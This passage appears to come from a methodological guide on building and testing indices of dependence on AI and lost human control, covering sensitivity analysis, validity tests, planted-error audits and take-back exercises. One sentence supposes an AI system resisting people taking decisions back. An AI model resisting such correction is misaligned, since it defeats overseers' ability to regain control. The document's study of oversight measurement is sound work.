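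1. List every choice that a competent builder could have made differently, including the indicators, the treatment of missing data, the anchors, the weights and the combining rule.
2. Give each choice its defensible alternatives, and a probability for each alternative.
3. Draw one alternative for every choice at random, and calculate the whole index with that combination.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
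5. Report the interval that contains, say, 90% of the results for each score and each rank.
6. Calculate how much of the variation comes from each choice.

The random draws matter because changing one choice at a time can miss the largest effects. In this invented example, a country's rank depends on the combining rule and on which expert sets the weights:

| | Expert A's weights | Expert B's weights |
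|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5th | 5th |
| Geometric mean | 5th | 13th |

The country ranks 5th with the arithmetic mean and Expert A's weights. It stays 5th if the builder changes either choice alone, but falls to 13th if the builder changes both.

Two indices measure how much each choice matters. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on that choice:

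first-order index = variance of the average result for each alternative / total variance

This is the same formula as the correlation ratio that Paruolo and colleagues use to measure an indicator's influence, with a builder's choice in place of the indicator. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if everyone agreed on everything else:

total index = average variance when all the other choices are fixed / total variance

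In the example, the four ranks have an average of 7 and a variance of 12. The average rank is 5 with the arithmetic mean and 9 with the geometric mean. These averages have a variance of 4, so the rule's first-order index is 4/12, or 0.33. With Expert A's weights, changing the rule doesn't change the rank, so the variance is 0. With Expert B's weights, the ranks are 5 and 13, which have a variance of 16. The two variances average 8, so the rule's total index is 8/12, or 0.67. The choice of expert has the same first-order and total indices. The gap between 0.33 and 0.67 comes from the interaction between the two choices.

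The choice with the highest first-order index is the one to settle first, because agreement on it would reduce the uncertainty most. If a choice has a total index of zero, the builder can pick any of the alternatives tested.

### What the full test found in a real index

The OECD handbook applied this procedure to the Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries. Each run drew one of three scaling methods, one of three combining rules, one of three weighting methods and one of 20 experts, and left out at most one indicator. The handbook then compared each country's new rank with its original one. Ranks shifted by almost three places on average, and the average reached nine in some runs that used pairwise majority. Countries in the middle of the table moved the most.

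The handbook repeated the test for 72 countries, assuming everyone had agreed to use an arithmetic mean. The table gives each choice's share of the variance in the average shift.

| Choice | First-order, rule open | Total, rule open | First-order, arithmetic mean agreed | Total, arithmetic mean agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining rule | 0.245 | 0.425 | | |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
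| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Scaling method | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Filling in missing data | | | 0.001 | 0.005 |

When the rule was allowed to vary, the first-order indices added up to only 0.5, so half of the variance came from combinations of choices. The weighting method had a first-order index of just 0.038, but it was involved in a third of the variance. A test that varied only the weights could easily have made the index look robust.

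Rankings were much steadier once the rule for combining the indicators was fixed. The handbook concludes that a robust index is highly unlikely if its builders disagree about that rule. Builders of an index of lost human control may well disagree, because the choice of rule depends on whether one institution can stand in for another.

Anchors can still matter even though the figures for scaling are near zero. The handbook compared scaling formulas, not different choices of where to set 100, and it looked only at ranks. Doubling the distance to every upper anchor halves every score but leaves the ranks from an arithmetic mean unchanged. A builder who publishes a level or a date therefore has to test that result directly.

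### The AI Overlord Index's own test

The Bureau of AI reports one test, in which the weights shift by up to 10 points and 80% of the resulting scores fall between 37.8 and 43.5. The free part of the issue doesn't describe how the weights are shifted, but the range is plausible. Moving each weight independently and randomly by up to 10 points, then rescaling them to total 100%, gives a range of about 37.8 to 43.3.

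The range leaves out the most extreme fifth of the results. Adding 10 points each to the weights on AI autonomy and on money and compute, and taking them from the two lowest-scoring dimensions, gives an index of 47.4. The opposite change gives 33.6. A limit of 10 points also treats the dimensions unequally, because it can nearly double the 12% weight on money and compute but can raise the 32% weight on AI autonomy by less than a third. The 80% is the share of the weights tried that put the index between 37.8 and 43.5, not the probability that the true loss of control lies in that range.

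The larger problem is that the test changes only the weights. The next table shows the results of changing one choice at a time, using a formula for the brakes that was inferred from the published figures.

| Choice | Alternative | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| As published | | 40.5 |
| Weights | Equal | 37.4 |
| Dimensions | Leave out what AI does on its own | 32.4 |
| Dimensions | Leave out how much we lean on AI | 45.2 |
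| Combining rule | Geometric mean of the scores | 36.3 |
| Combining rule | Geometric mean of remaining control | 43.2 |
| Strength of the brakes | 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 36.9 |
| Upper anchors | 0.8 times as far away | 50.6 |
| Upper anchors | Twice as far away | 20.3 |

Seven of the eight alternatives fall outside the published range, and combining alternatives moves the index further. Leaving out AI autonomy and doubling the distance to the anchors gives 16.2, while leaving out how much we rely on AI and bringing the anchors closer gives 56.5. Some alternatives are more reasonable than others, but a builder who considers doubling the distance absurd should be able to explain why.

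Testing the weights is no substitute for testing the anchors. Munda and Nardo (2005) show in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that the right weights in a weighted sum depend on the scales, so changing one dimension's weight has much the same effect as moving its anchor. But the weights must add up to 100%, so they can't all fall together, and no test of the weights can reproduce the effect of setting every anchor too close.

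Some builders test even less, trying only one alternative set of weights. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) codes 409 laws and policies on misinformation and tests its Composite Power Index this way. A single alternative may happen to change little. In the Human Development Index, Ireland stays ahead of Canada if education gets half the weight and the other two dimensions get a quarter each. If health gets half instead, Canada moves ahead. A builder who tried only the first alternative would report that Ireland's lead was robust.

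### A date that moves by years

The Bureau of AI's test also leaves out the rule that turns the index into a date. If the weights changed only the index's present level and not its pace, the range from 37.8 to 43.5 would put the projected end of human control between September 2031 and March 2032. The same rule applied to the October 2025 figures gives April 2029, more than two years before those dates, so the projection is less precise than the six-month range suggests. The next table applies the rule to several months in the index's current series.

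| Latest month | Index | Rise over 12 months | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 2043 |
| January 2025 | 15.0 | 9.9 | 2033 |
| April 2025 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 2031 |
| October 2025 | 29.0 | 20.1 | 2029 |
| January 2026 | 30.2 | 15.2 | 2030 |
| August 2026 | 37.9 | 10.7 | 2032 |
| October 2026 | 40.5 | 11.5 | 2031 |

The projected date moved 14 years closer between October 2024 and October 2025. Some of its movement has little to do with AI. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the index barely changed, from 30.3 to 30.2, but the projected date moved almost a year later, mainly because the jump of January 2025, when the OpenRouter data was added, had dropped out of the 12-month window.

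The date is more sensitive to the index's yearly pace than to its level. At present, one extra point on the index, with the pace unchanged, brings the date forward by a month, while one extra point in the yearly pace brings it forward by five months. The pace is also harder to measure, because it is the difference between two monthly values and contains the errors of both. Measuring it over 24 months instead of 12 would move the date to the summer of 2030.

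Projecting the index along a straight line is another choice. The index rose by 40% between October 2025 and October 2026, and if it kept growing by 40% a year, it would reach 100 around the middle of 2029. That rise also closed 16% of the remaining distance to 100, and if the index closed 16% of what was left every year, it would never reach 100. All three patterns fit those two Octobers exactly, but none fits October 2024. Extended back to that month, they give values between 15 and 21, while the index was actually 8.9.

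The Bureau of AI tells readers what last month's date was and why the date has changed. But a reader who sees a change of one month may conclude that the projection is stable, even though the rule's history includes swings of several years.

### Testing an index measured in dollars

An index of loss on withdrawal needs the same kind of test. The builder has to vary the estimates of what each sector could do without AI, the length of the withdrawal, and any value placed on deaths. This index doesn't require the builder to pick weights for freight and advertising, so the test doesn't have to cover them.

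In the earlier example, freight companies would produce $420 million of value added in 30 days without AI, and advertising firms $950 million. Suppose the freight estimate could be wrong by up to $40 million either way and the advertising estimate by up to $10 million. Suppose also that every error in those ranges is equally likely and that the two errors are independent. The total loss, originally estimated at $250 million, could then be anywhere from $200 million to $300 million. The freight estimate would account for 94% of the variance in the total, because variance grows with the square of the range.

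This result is more useful than a list of the weights that matter most, because the builder can see from it that the research budget should go to freight, for example to studying outages or paying companies to practise planning routes by hand. Better evidence on freight would shrink the interval. If the index also depends on how much prosperity a right of appeal is worth, it should report that uncertainty separately, because evidence can't reduce it.

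### What to publish, and when to withhold the number

The size of the interval depends on which alternatives are tested. A builder can make an index look robust by testing only small changes, and an opponent can make it look worthless by including choices that nobody would defend. The builder should therefore list the alternatives and their probabilities next to the interval, with a reason for each. The builder should also publish the data and code so that critics can add alternatives the builder didn't think of.

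The builder should report an interval for each score and rank. For each important comparison, the builder should state whether one case dominates the other and, if not, how robust the lead is. The report should also include the first-order and total sensitivity indices to show which choices matter most. If the builder projects a date, the report should include the dates that the same rule would have given in the past.

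Some results should stop the builder from publishing a single number:

- Defensible alternatives disagree about the main conclusion, such as whether dependence rose or fell. A dashboard would show which dimensions rose and which fell.
- Most of the variation comes from a disagreement about values that no evidence can settle. The builder can publish one figure for each position, such as one for people who think courts can make up for a weak parliament and one for people who don't.
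- The interval covers levels that the builder describes in very different terms, such as "people keep control" and "AI is in charge".
- A projected date has repeatedly moved by years within a single year.

Given these test results, the Bureau of AI could safely report that its index before brakes rose in October, because the rise appears under almost any weights. It shouldn't publish 40.5 as a single figure until it has justified its anchors, and it should withdraw the date of December 2031.

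## Checking that the index measures dependence

An index can pass every robustness test and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose someone builds an index of "dependence on AI" from three good surveys of how many firms use AI. The surveys agree closely, so the ranking of countries hardly changes with the weights, the combining rule or the treatment of missing data. The index is very robust, but it measures adoption rather than dependence.

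An index is valid to the degree that evidence supports reading it as a measure of what it is named after, and much of that evidence has to come from outside the index. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) introduces the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI developers on how far affected people can shape their systems. Two people independently code a sample of the evidence, and the builder leaves out one pillar at a time to see whether the ranking changes. These two checks test consistency, while a third uses outside evidence by comparing the scores with other indices, but those indices could share the same mistake.

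### Four kinds of validity

| Kind | Question | Test for an index of dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the indicators cover every part of the definition? | Ask people who didn't build the index to match each indicator to a part of the definition, and look for parts left over |
| Convergent | Does the index agree with other measures of the same thing? | Compare firms' scores with engineers' estimates of how long each firm could work without AI |
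| Discriminant | Does the index differ from measures of other things? | Check that it isn't a second measure of income, internet use or AI adoption |
| Predictive | Does the index forecast what it should? | Check that places with high scores lose more when an AI service fails |

Dependence is how much society would lose if AI were withdrawn, so an index with good content validity needs indicators for the value of what AI does, the quality of the fallback and the cost of switching. The share of businesses that use AI doesn't measure the fallback or the cost of switching. A test of convergent validity compares the index with another measure of dependence, and the two should use different methods. Two surveys of the same managers would agree even if all the managers overestimated how well their staff could work without AI.

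Discriminant validity is the hardest to show. Rich countries have better internet access, more AI and more output to lose, so almost any index of dependence will correlate with all three. Some correlation with adoption is also unavoidable, because a firm that never uses AI has little to lose directly. The builder therefore has to show that the index predicts losses better than adoption does by itself. Partial correlation measures what the index adds:

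partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the index and the loss, r₂ between the index and adoption, and r₃ between adoption and the loss. Suppose adoption correlates 0.55 with the loss. An index that correlates 0.5 with the loss and 0.9 with adoption has a partial correlation of only 0.01, so anyone who knows the adoption rate learns almost nothing more about the loss from the index. An index that correlates 0.7 with the loss and 0.6 with adoption has a partial correlation of 0.55.

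Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations distinguished reliance from amount of use. Its instructions for rating reliance focused on what happens when the AI is unavailable. A user who could function normally without it got a rating of "none", however much they used it.

Good predictions don't show what a score means, either. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer whose software accurately predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. That accuracy doesn't justify reading a low score as a lack of diligence, because people also leave over bad working conditions or better offers. Similarly, an index might predict losses during AI outages only because it picks out places with unreliable internet connections.

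### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Withdrawing AI is the best available test because it produces the loss that the index is supposed to measure. In an early example, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks from the end of March 2023 because of privacy concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the output of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain in the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the four after it. If output changed in Italy but not in the other countries, the ban was the likely cause.

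Overall, losing ChatGPT made no clear difference to how much Italian programmers produced. Their chance of closing an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the average of 1.4%. Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub since 2017) seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by 1.9 points from an average of 23%, although the margin of error just includes zero. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with faults they couldn't recognise.

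*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban using 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban began to four weeks after it ended. It found that losing ChatGPT cut output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. It also found that novices' output depended on ChatGPT the most, the reverse of the earlier result. Both results could be right if novices at first avoided some bad code and only later got stuck on problems they couldn't solve alone. The studies also measure output differently. One records whether a user did anything that day, and the other counts actions per week.

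Both results describe dependence at the time of the ban, and an index builder shouldn't assume they hold today. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began. GitHub Copilot and other AI tools remained available, so the ban tested dependence on one replaceable supplier, and Italians' interest in software that could get round the ban jumped within days. The ban also affected only one country, so it can't show whether an index ranks countries correctly.

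Italy's ban on ChatGPT can show whether a score predicts which firms lose more when they lose access to AI. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used the ban in roughly this way in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the shares of Italian firms with high exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of similar European firms. An index of dependence should pass a test like this, but share prices are a poor measure of the loss itself, because investors may have been reacting to the prospect of years of stricter regulation rather than to what firms lost during the ban.

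### Outages in 2025 and 2026

AI services now fail often enough to provide many small tests. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 outages and other incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu studied people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when someone releases a new program and when existing programs trade.

| Activity of the same group of operators | Level compared with normal |
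|---|---|
| Operators releasing new trading programs, on the day of an eight-hour disruption | 0.67 |
| The same, one day later | 0.82 |
| The same, two days later | 0.66 |
| The same, three days later | 1.23 |
| Trades by existing arbitrage programs during outages | 0.99 |

Operators apparently needed AI to write programs but not to run them. The figure of 1.23 suggests they caught up on some of the delayed work, though it could be due to chance. Over the four days, releases were still about 15% below normal. The number of operators releasing contracts unrelated to trading didn't fall, which makes it less likely that a wider technical failure caused the drop.

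This is a useful model for testing discriminant validity. An index based on how much of the operators' code AI had written would give the operators a single high score. An index of dependence should give them a high score for developing programs and a low score for trading with those programs, and the outages support that distinction.

ChatGPT outages also reduce stock trading. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) found that trading volume by small investors fell by 5.6%, with no significant effect in a placebo test. Singapore Management University reports that one of its professors found that outages reduced trading volume by roughly 10%. By comparison, earlier research found a fall of 3% to 7% on the first full day of power cuts affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. The other 99.5% still had power, so the comparison doesn't show that investors need ChatGPT more than electricity.

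A fall in trading isn't necessarily a loss, either, because small investors who trade less may save money on fees and bad decisions. These studies show that people were using AI to trade, but a test of dependence has to measure whether they are worse off without it.

### What short outages leave out

People can postpone work for a few days, especially if they know when they will get the AI back. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without chatbots for four days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study ended, some accepted lower-quality work, and some worked overtime. A count of finished tasks would have missed the lower quality and the overtime. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Voluntary tests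 can therefore miss the people who depend on AI most.

Short outages also reveal little about whether skills are fading. In the model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), AI normally makes up for the skills people have lost, which can hide the loss. When AI fails or meets an unfamiliar problem, output drops in proportion to both the severity of that shock and the amount of skill lost. A mild shock therefore produces a small drop even if the loss of skill is large.

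Measuring lost skill requires repeated tests of the same people without AI. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants who had asked AI for direct answers later solved 65% of problems without it. They did worse than every other group and worse than on their own earlier test, and they gave up more often. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. AI can also teach lasting skills. Wu cites a study in which customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant was down.

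A short outage can't show whether people have lost control, because everyone expects the AI system to come back and be used as before. Output might fall sharply in an office whose managers are free to replace the system, and might not fall at all in an office where nobody is allowed to replace it.

### Planting errors and taking decisions back

Planting errors among AI recommendations can resolve the ambiguity of the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject. The table shows a hypothetical office that handles 1,000 recommendations a year and never rejects a correct one.

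| | Last year | This year, if the AI improved | This year, if staff checked less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Share of errors that staff catch | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Overrides | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Errors that take effect | 20 | 4 | 84 |
| Expected catches if auditors plant 50 errors | 40 | 40 | 8 |

A fall in the override rate from 8% to 1.6% could mean that the AI is making fewer mistakes or that staff are catching fewer of them. Auditors can tell which by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the staff catch. They also need to stop any planted error that staff miss from taking effect, and check how often staff reject correct recommendations, since people who reject everything would catch every error.

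Catching errors one at a time still leaves the AI system in place. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations also assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A take-back exercise tests this directly. For example, a welfare office could switch its AI system to standby for two weeks and let staff decide every claim. Observers would record how long staff take to get started, how many claims they decide on time, and how many decisions an independent panel would reverse.

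The exercise should also include a change of policy. Staff might apply a more generous rule for disabled applicants, then put the same rule into the AI system when it returns. If they can process claims by hand but have no authority to change how the AI decides them, they have the skill but lack control over the system. The economists in the earlier central bank example would be in the same position.

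Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet be unable to stop using it for lack of a workable alternative. An exercise that managers abandon after a day because the backlog is too large should therefore count as a failure, even if every member of staff was competent. Exercises should also come with little warning, so that offices don't have time to bring back retired staff for the fortnight.

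### A health index meets a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index shows that an index can be hard to validate even when the event it was built for happens. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, just before COVID-19 spread around the world. They scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

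*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reported one of the first tests of the index. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more reported deaths per person. In a fuller statistical model, the index had no clear effect on deaths, while each extra percentage point in the share of people aged 65 or over raised the death rate by about 10%. The index also barely helped predict how quickly a country found its first case, which depended mostly on air travel from China.

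Later studies found different relationships. In the table, a negative correlation means that better-prepared countries had fewer deaths, as the index's makers would expect.

| Study | Outcome | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported deaths, first half of 2020 | +0.31 |
| Goldschmidt, 20 European countries | Reported deaths, mid-2020 | +0.52 |
| Goldschmidt, the same countries | Reported deaths, end of 2021 | −0.71 |
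| Ledesma and colleagues, 183 countries | Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | +0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues, the same countries | Excess deaths adjusted for age | −0.39 |

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, concludes that early critics judged the index too soon. The virus had reached countries at different times, and four of the five countries with the fewest deaths per person in July 2020 were among the five with the most a year later. But income per person predicted excess deaths in these countries as well as the index did (−0.71 against −0.69), so the index passed a predictive test but not a discriminant one.

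Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct two distortions. Countries with weak health systems miss many COVID-19 deaths, so they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number. Older populations are also more vulnerable, so they divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the US rate. After they also adjusted for income, each five-point rise in the index was associated with a 0.21 decrease in this ratio, which averaged 1.79 worldwide.

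*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the effect of each correction. In its model, which also adjusts for income, a 10% higher index was associated with 3% more reported deaths after 300 days. After correcting for missing deaths, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after also correcting for age, 10% fewer. Only the last result was near the usual threshold for statistical significance. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) also attribute much of the puzzle to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

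This partly vindicates the index, but the result depends on whose estimate of excess deaths is right. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. With estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths, the relationship disappeared. According to the GHS Index website, the Nuclear Threat Initiative also took part in the reanalysis. That is a good reason to choose the outcome and the adjustments before anyone sees the data, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

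The detailed results raise another discriminant problem. Government effectiveness, one component of the index, correlated more strongly with age-adjusted deaths (−0.60) than the whole index did (−0.39), so much of what the index predicted may have come from good government in general rather than preparation for epidemics. The United States had the highest overall score but did worse than 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study. The index may also work only in some places. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre summarises later research that supports it as a predictor for non-island countries.

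Researchers testing an AI index could easily repeat the mistake of relying on reported losses. A hospital that has practised working without AI may log every delayed scan during an outage, while an unprepared hospital records nothing. The prepared hospital would then seem to have lost more. Researchers should instead compare the number of patients each hospital treats during the outage with the number it would normally treat, just as estimates of excess deaths compare actual deaths with the number expected.

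### Nineteen measures of financial risk

Researchers have more chances to test measures of financial risk because recessions recur. In *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2016) tested 19 measures that others had proposed as signs of danger in the financial system. They used several decades of data to check whether each measure could predict the worst fifth of outcomes for industrial production. To imitate real forecasting, they estimated each relationship from earlier data and tested it on later data.

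Few of the measures predicted downturns reliably by themselves. The volatility of financial companies' share prices was one that did, while that of other companies' shares was much less informative. Indices that combined the 19 measures did better. One method gave more weight to measures that had better predicted bad outcomes, which is possible only when some bad outcomes have already occurred.

The measures were also more informative about severe downturns than about typical changes in production. The same may be true of an index of dependence, so a test should cover the worst losses as well as the average. Testing many measures also makes false successes likely. If 19 useless measures each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. The same problem arises when a builder tries 19 versions of an index and reports the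 best.

### A loss that nobody has observed

Nobody has observed society irreversibly losing control to AI, so we can't check an index against it. Waiting for that to happen would defeat the purpose of the index, and even an apparently permanent loss might turn out to be reversible 20 years later.

More data of the present kind won't remove the difficulty with the upper anchor of the AI Overlord Index. Suppose one theory holds that people can no longer take back control once an index passes 60, and another holds that they always can. Both fit everything that has happened while the index has been below 60. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that observations can't show which of two explanations is true if both fit all of them.

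Partial tests can support narrower statements. A successful take-back exercise shows that certain people could take back certain decisions that year, with the AI supplier cooperating. If 100 randomly chosen offices all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence, and the offices that would fail might include those running the electricity grid. The exercises also take place one office at a time. They don't show what would happen if every office needed the same experts at once, or if an AI system resisted.

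Repeated exercises can also show whether control is getting harder to recover. If the typical time to take decisions back rises from two days to two weeks to two months over three years, people have good reason to act, whether or not a point of no return exists. An index that predicts which offices will fail next year has some validity as a measure of *recoverable* loss of control. Using it to measure permanent loss requires an argument about mechanisms, such as staff retiring before they can train replacements, and researchers can test each step of that argument separately.

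### A test plan with predictions recorded in advance

Recording predictions in advance prevents a builder from choosing the outcome, the adjustments or the version of the index after seeing which works. For an index that scores organisations, the plan could run as follows:

1. Recruit 200 organisations, such as hospitals, freight companies, banks and local councils. Calculate each one's index score, and record its AI use, income and internet use.
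2. Publish the scores, the predictions and the computer code for the analysis, with a date that nobody can alter.
3. Choose half of the organisations at random to work without AI for five days, with the AI on standby for emergencies. The other half carry on as usual for comparison, and the groups swap places a month later.
4. Measure lost output over those five days and the following two weeks, so that work people merely postponed doesn't count as lost. Include overtime and a check on quality.
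5. Repeat the analysis for the next three unplanned outages that last at least eight hours.
6. Run take-back exercises with planted errors in the same organisations.
7. Publish every result, including failures and the organisations that dropped out.

The number 200 comes from the discriminant test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of r at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about

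(2.8 / arctanh r)² + 3

organisations, plus one for each factor they adjust for. For a correlation of 0.2 and three factors, that makes 197. Recruiting a few more would allow for dropouts.

| Prediction recorded in advance | What to conclude if it fails |
|---|---|
| The quarter of organisations with the highest scores lose at least twice as large a share of output as the lowest quarter | The index doesn't measure dependence |
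| The index still predicts losses after adjustment for AI use, income and internet use | It adds nothing to simpler figures, and the builder should publish those instead |
| Among organisations with similar AI use, those with tested manual procedures lose less | The indicators of fallback are poor |
| Organisations that score high on lost control catch fewer planted errors and take longer to take decisions back | The control score measures something else, such as delegation |

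If the first prediction holds but the second fails, the index may still be useful as a measure of adoption, provided the builder renames it.

The builder of a monthly index for the whole world has no second world to compare it with, but can still make predictions that might fail. The Bureau of AI could state now how much output it expects the world to lose in an eight-hour AI outage, and predict that the loss will grow as its score for dependence on AI rises. If the score rose while similar outages caused smaller losses, the score would probably be measuring use rather than dependence. Checking whether the index reaches 52 in October 2027, as its current pace implies, would be a much weaker test, because it would only show that the index's past values predict its later ones.

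## What critics found in governance indices and how their makers replied

Scholars have argued for two decades over indices of good government, and many of their objections also apply to an index of dependence on AI. Much of the argument concerns the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which World Bank staff first published in 1999. The indicators score more than 200 economies on six dimensions: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law, and control of corruption. The Bank combines perceptions that other organisations gather from households, firms and experts, and collects no new data itself.

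Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, defend using perceptions to measure governance. Corruption often leaves no paper trail, practice can differ from the law, and a government can't improve perceptions just by passing a law that an index counts. People also act on what they believe, so a firm that expects unfair courts may not invest even if the courts are fair.

### How agreement turns into weight

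The World Bank combines its sources with the unobserved components model, the method that the earlier example applied to three surveys of AI use. It treats each source as a noisy signal of a hidden quantity, such as the true control of corruption:

source's figure = α + β × (governance + error)

The numbers α and β put the sources on a common scale. A source that marks countries out of 10 but rarely gives less than 6 needs different values from one that uses the whole range. Each source's weight is then proportional to its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The model also gives the uncertainty of the result:

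standard deviation = 1 / √(1 + the sum of all the precisions)

The three surveys had precisions of 4, 2 and 1, so the standard deviation is 1/√8, or 0.35. Multiplying by 1.64 gives a 90% margin of error of ±0.58, on a scale where most countries lie between −2.5 and 2.5.

The World Bank publishes these margins next to the scores, which few of the AI indices do. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that just over 60% of pairs of countries had clearly different scores in 2024, so a ranking can't reliably order the rest. Between 2004 and 2024, only about 7% of scores clearly improved and 6% clearly declined.

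As with the surveys, a source gets a high weight if it agrees with the others. But sources can also disagree because they cover different things. If ten sources cover bribes to the police and an eleventh covers companies that pay to have laws written for them, the model would treat most of what is distinctive about the eleventh as error, even if that kind of corruption did the most damage.

### Errors that several sources share

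In 2006, Christiane Arndt and Charles Oman published a critique of governance indicators for the OECD. Their companion paper, Oman and Arndt (2006), *Governance Indicators for Development*, describes the use of such indicators as booming. One of their objections was that the sources aren't independent. Experts who read the same reports, or each other's ratings, can make the same mistakes, so adding more experts improves the result less than the margins of error suggest.

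An invented example shows how much this can matter. Five agencies rate corruption in many countries, and each agency's errors vary as much as the true levels of corruption do. Four rely on the same newspapers, which account for half the variance of their errors. The fifth does its own interviews.

| | Weights from a model that assumes independent errors | Best weights, if the builder knew about the newspapers |
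|---|---|---|
| Each of the four agencies | 22% | 11% |
| The fifth agency | 4% | 28% |
| Margin of error the model reports | ±0.45 | ±0.86 |
| Actual margin of error | ±1.02 | ±0.86 |

The fifth agency is as accurate as each of the other four and doesn't share their mistakes, so it should get two and a half times the weight of each. The index instead gives it a sixth of the weight of each, because it treats the four agencies' shared mistakes as agreement about the truth. The real margin of error is also more than twice the reported one.

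The indicators' makers, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, replied to this objection in *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project* (2007), which rejects eleven criticisms from four papers. They argued that related sources are unlikely to have exactly correlated errors, and that sources may agree because they are right. Both points are true, but neither removes the problem. It arises in the example above even though the four agencies' errors have a correlation of only 0.5. Agreement can come from accuracy or shared mistakes, so it can't by itself justify a high weight.

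Later evidence on correlated errors is mixed. Kaufmann and Kraay found no clear sign of them in 2024. Tarverdi and Magnusson (2020), in *Measuring governance*, allowed for correlated errors within groups of sources and got estimates that differed from the originals by a statistically significant amount. The World Bank excludes ratings, such as Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, that explicitly build on other ratings, but this doesn't remove any errors that experts share because they read the same news.

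The tests published with the 2025 revision don't settle the matter either. Jiang and colleagues left out one source at a time, and the new scores correlated with the full ones at 0.96 to 1.00. When they weighted all sources equally, the correlations for 2024 were at least 0.97. But the five agencies would pass the same tests, because four sources that make the same mistake outweigh the fifth under either set of weights. The agencies' equally weighted scores would correlate with the model's at 0.99, and leaving out any one agency would give correlations of at least 0.98.

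### Recent growth and the interests of business

Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued that people rate a government more highly when the economy has been growing, whatever the quality of its institutions. Researchers call this a halo effect. Kurtz and Schrank found that countries that had grown faster over the previous two years got better ratings for government effectiveness, after adjusting for income, education and population.

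Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), in *Growth and Governance*, repeated the test for all six dimensions and seven years, running 42 regressions in all. Recent growth was associated with significantly better scores in 32. They then used the logarithm of income and replaced the measure of education with secondary school enrolment, which raised the number of countries from about 100 to about 150. After these changes, only six regressions showed the effect, and seven showed the opposite.

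Those changes seem reasonable, and they show that the original finding was fragile, though not quite that growth has no influence. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce about one significant result in each direction among the 42 regressions, although the regressions overlap too much for a strict comparison.

Kaufmann and colleagues also suggested that the original result could arise because good government causes growth over decades, and countries that have grown for decades have usually grown recently too. When they added growth over the previous 20 years to the analysis, recent growth remained significant in only one of five periods. They found a similar pattern with a separate measure of how professional the civil service is, which Kurtz and Schrank themselves regarded as free of such bias.

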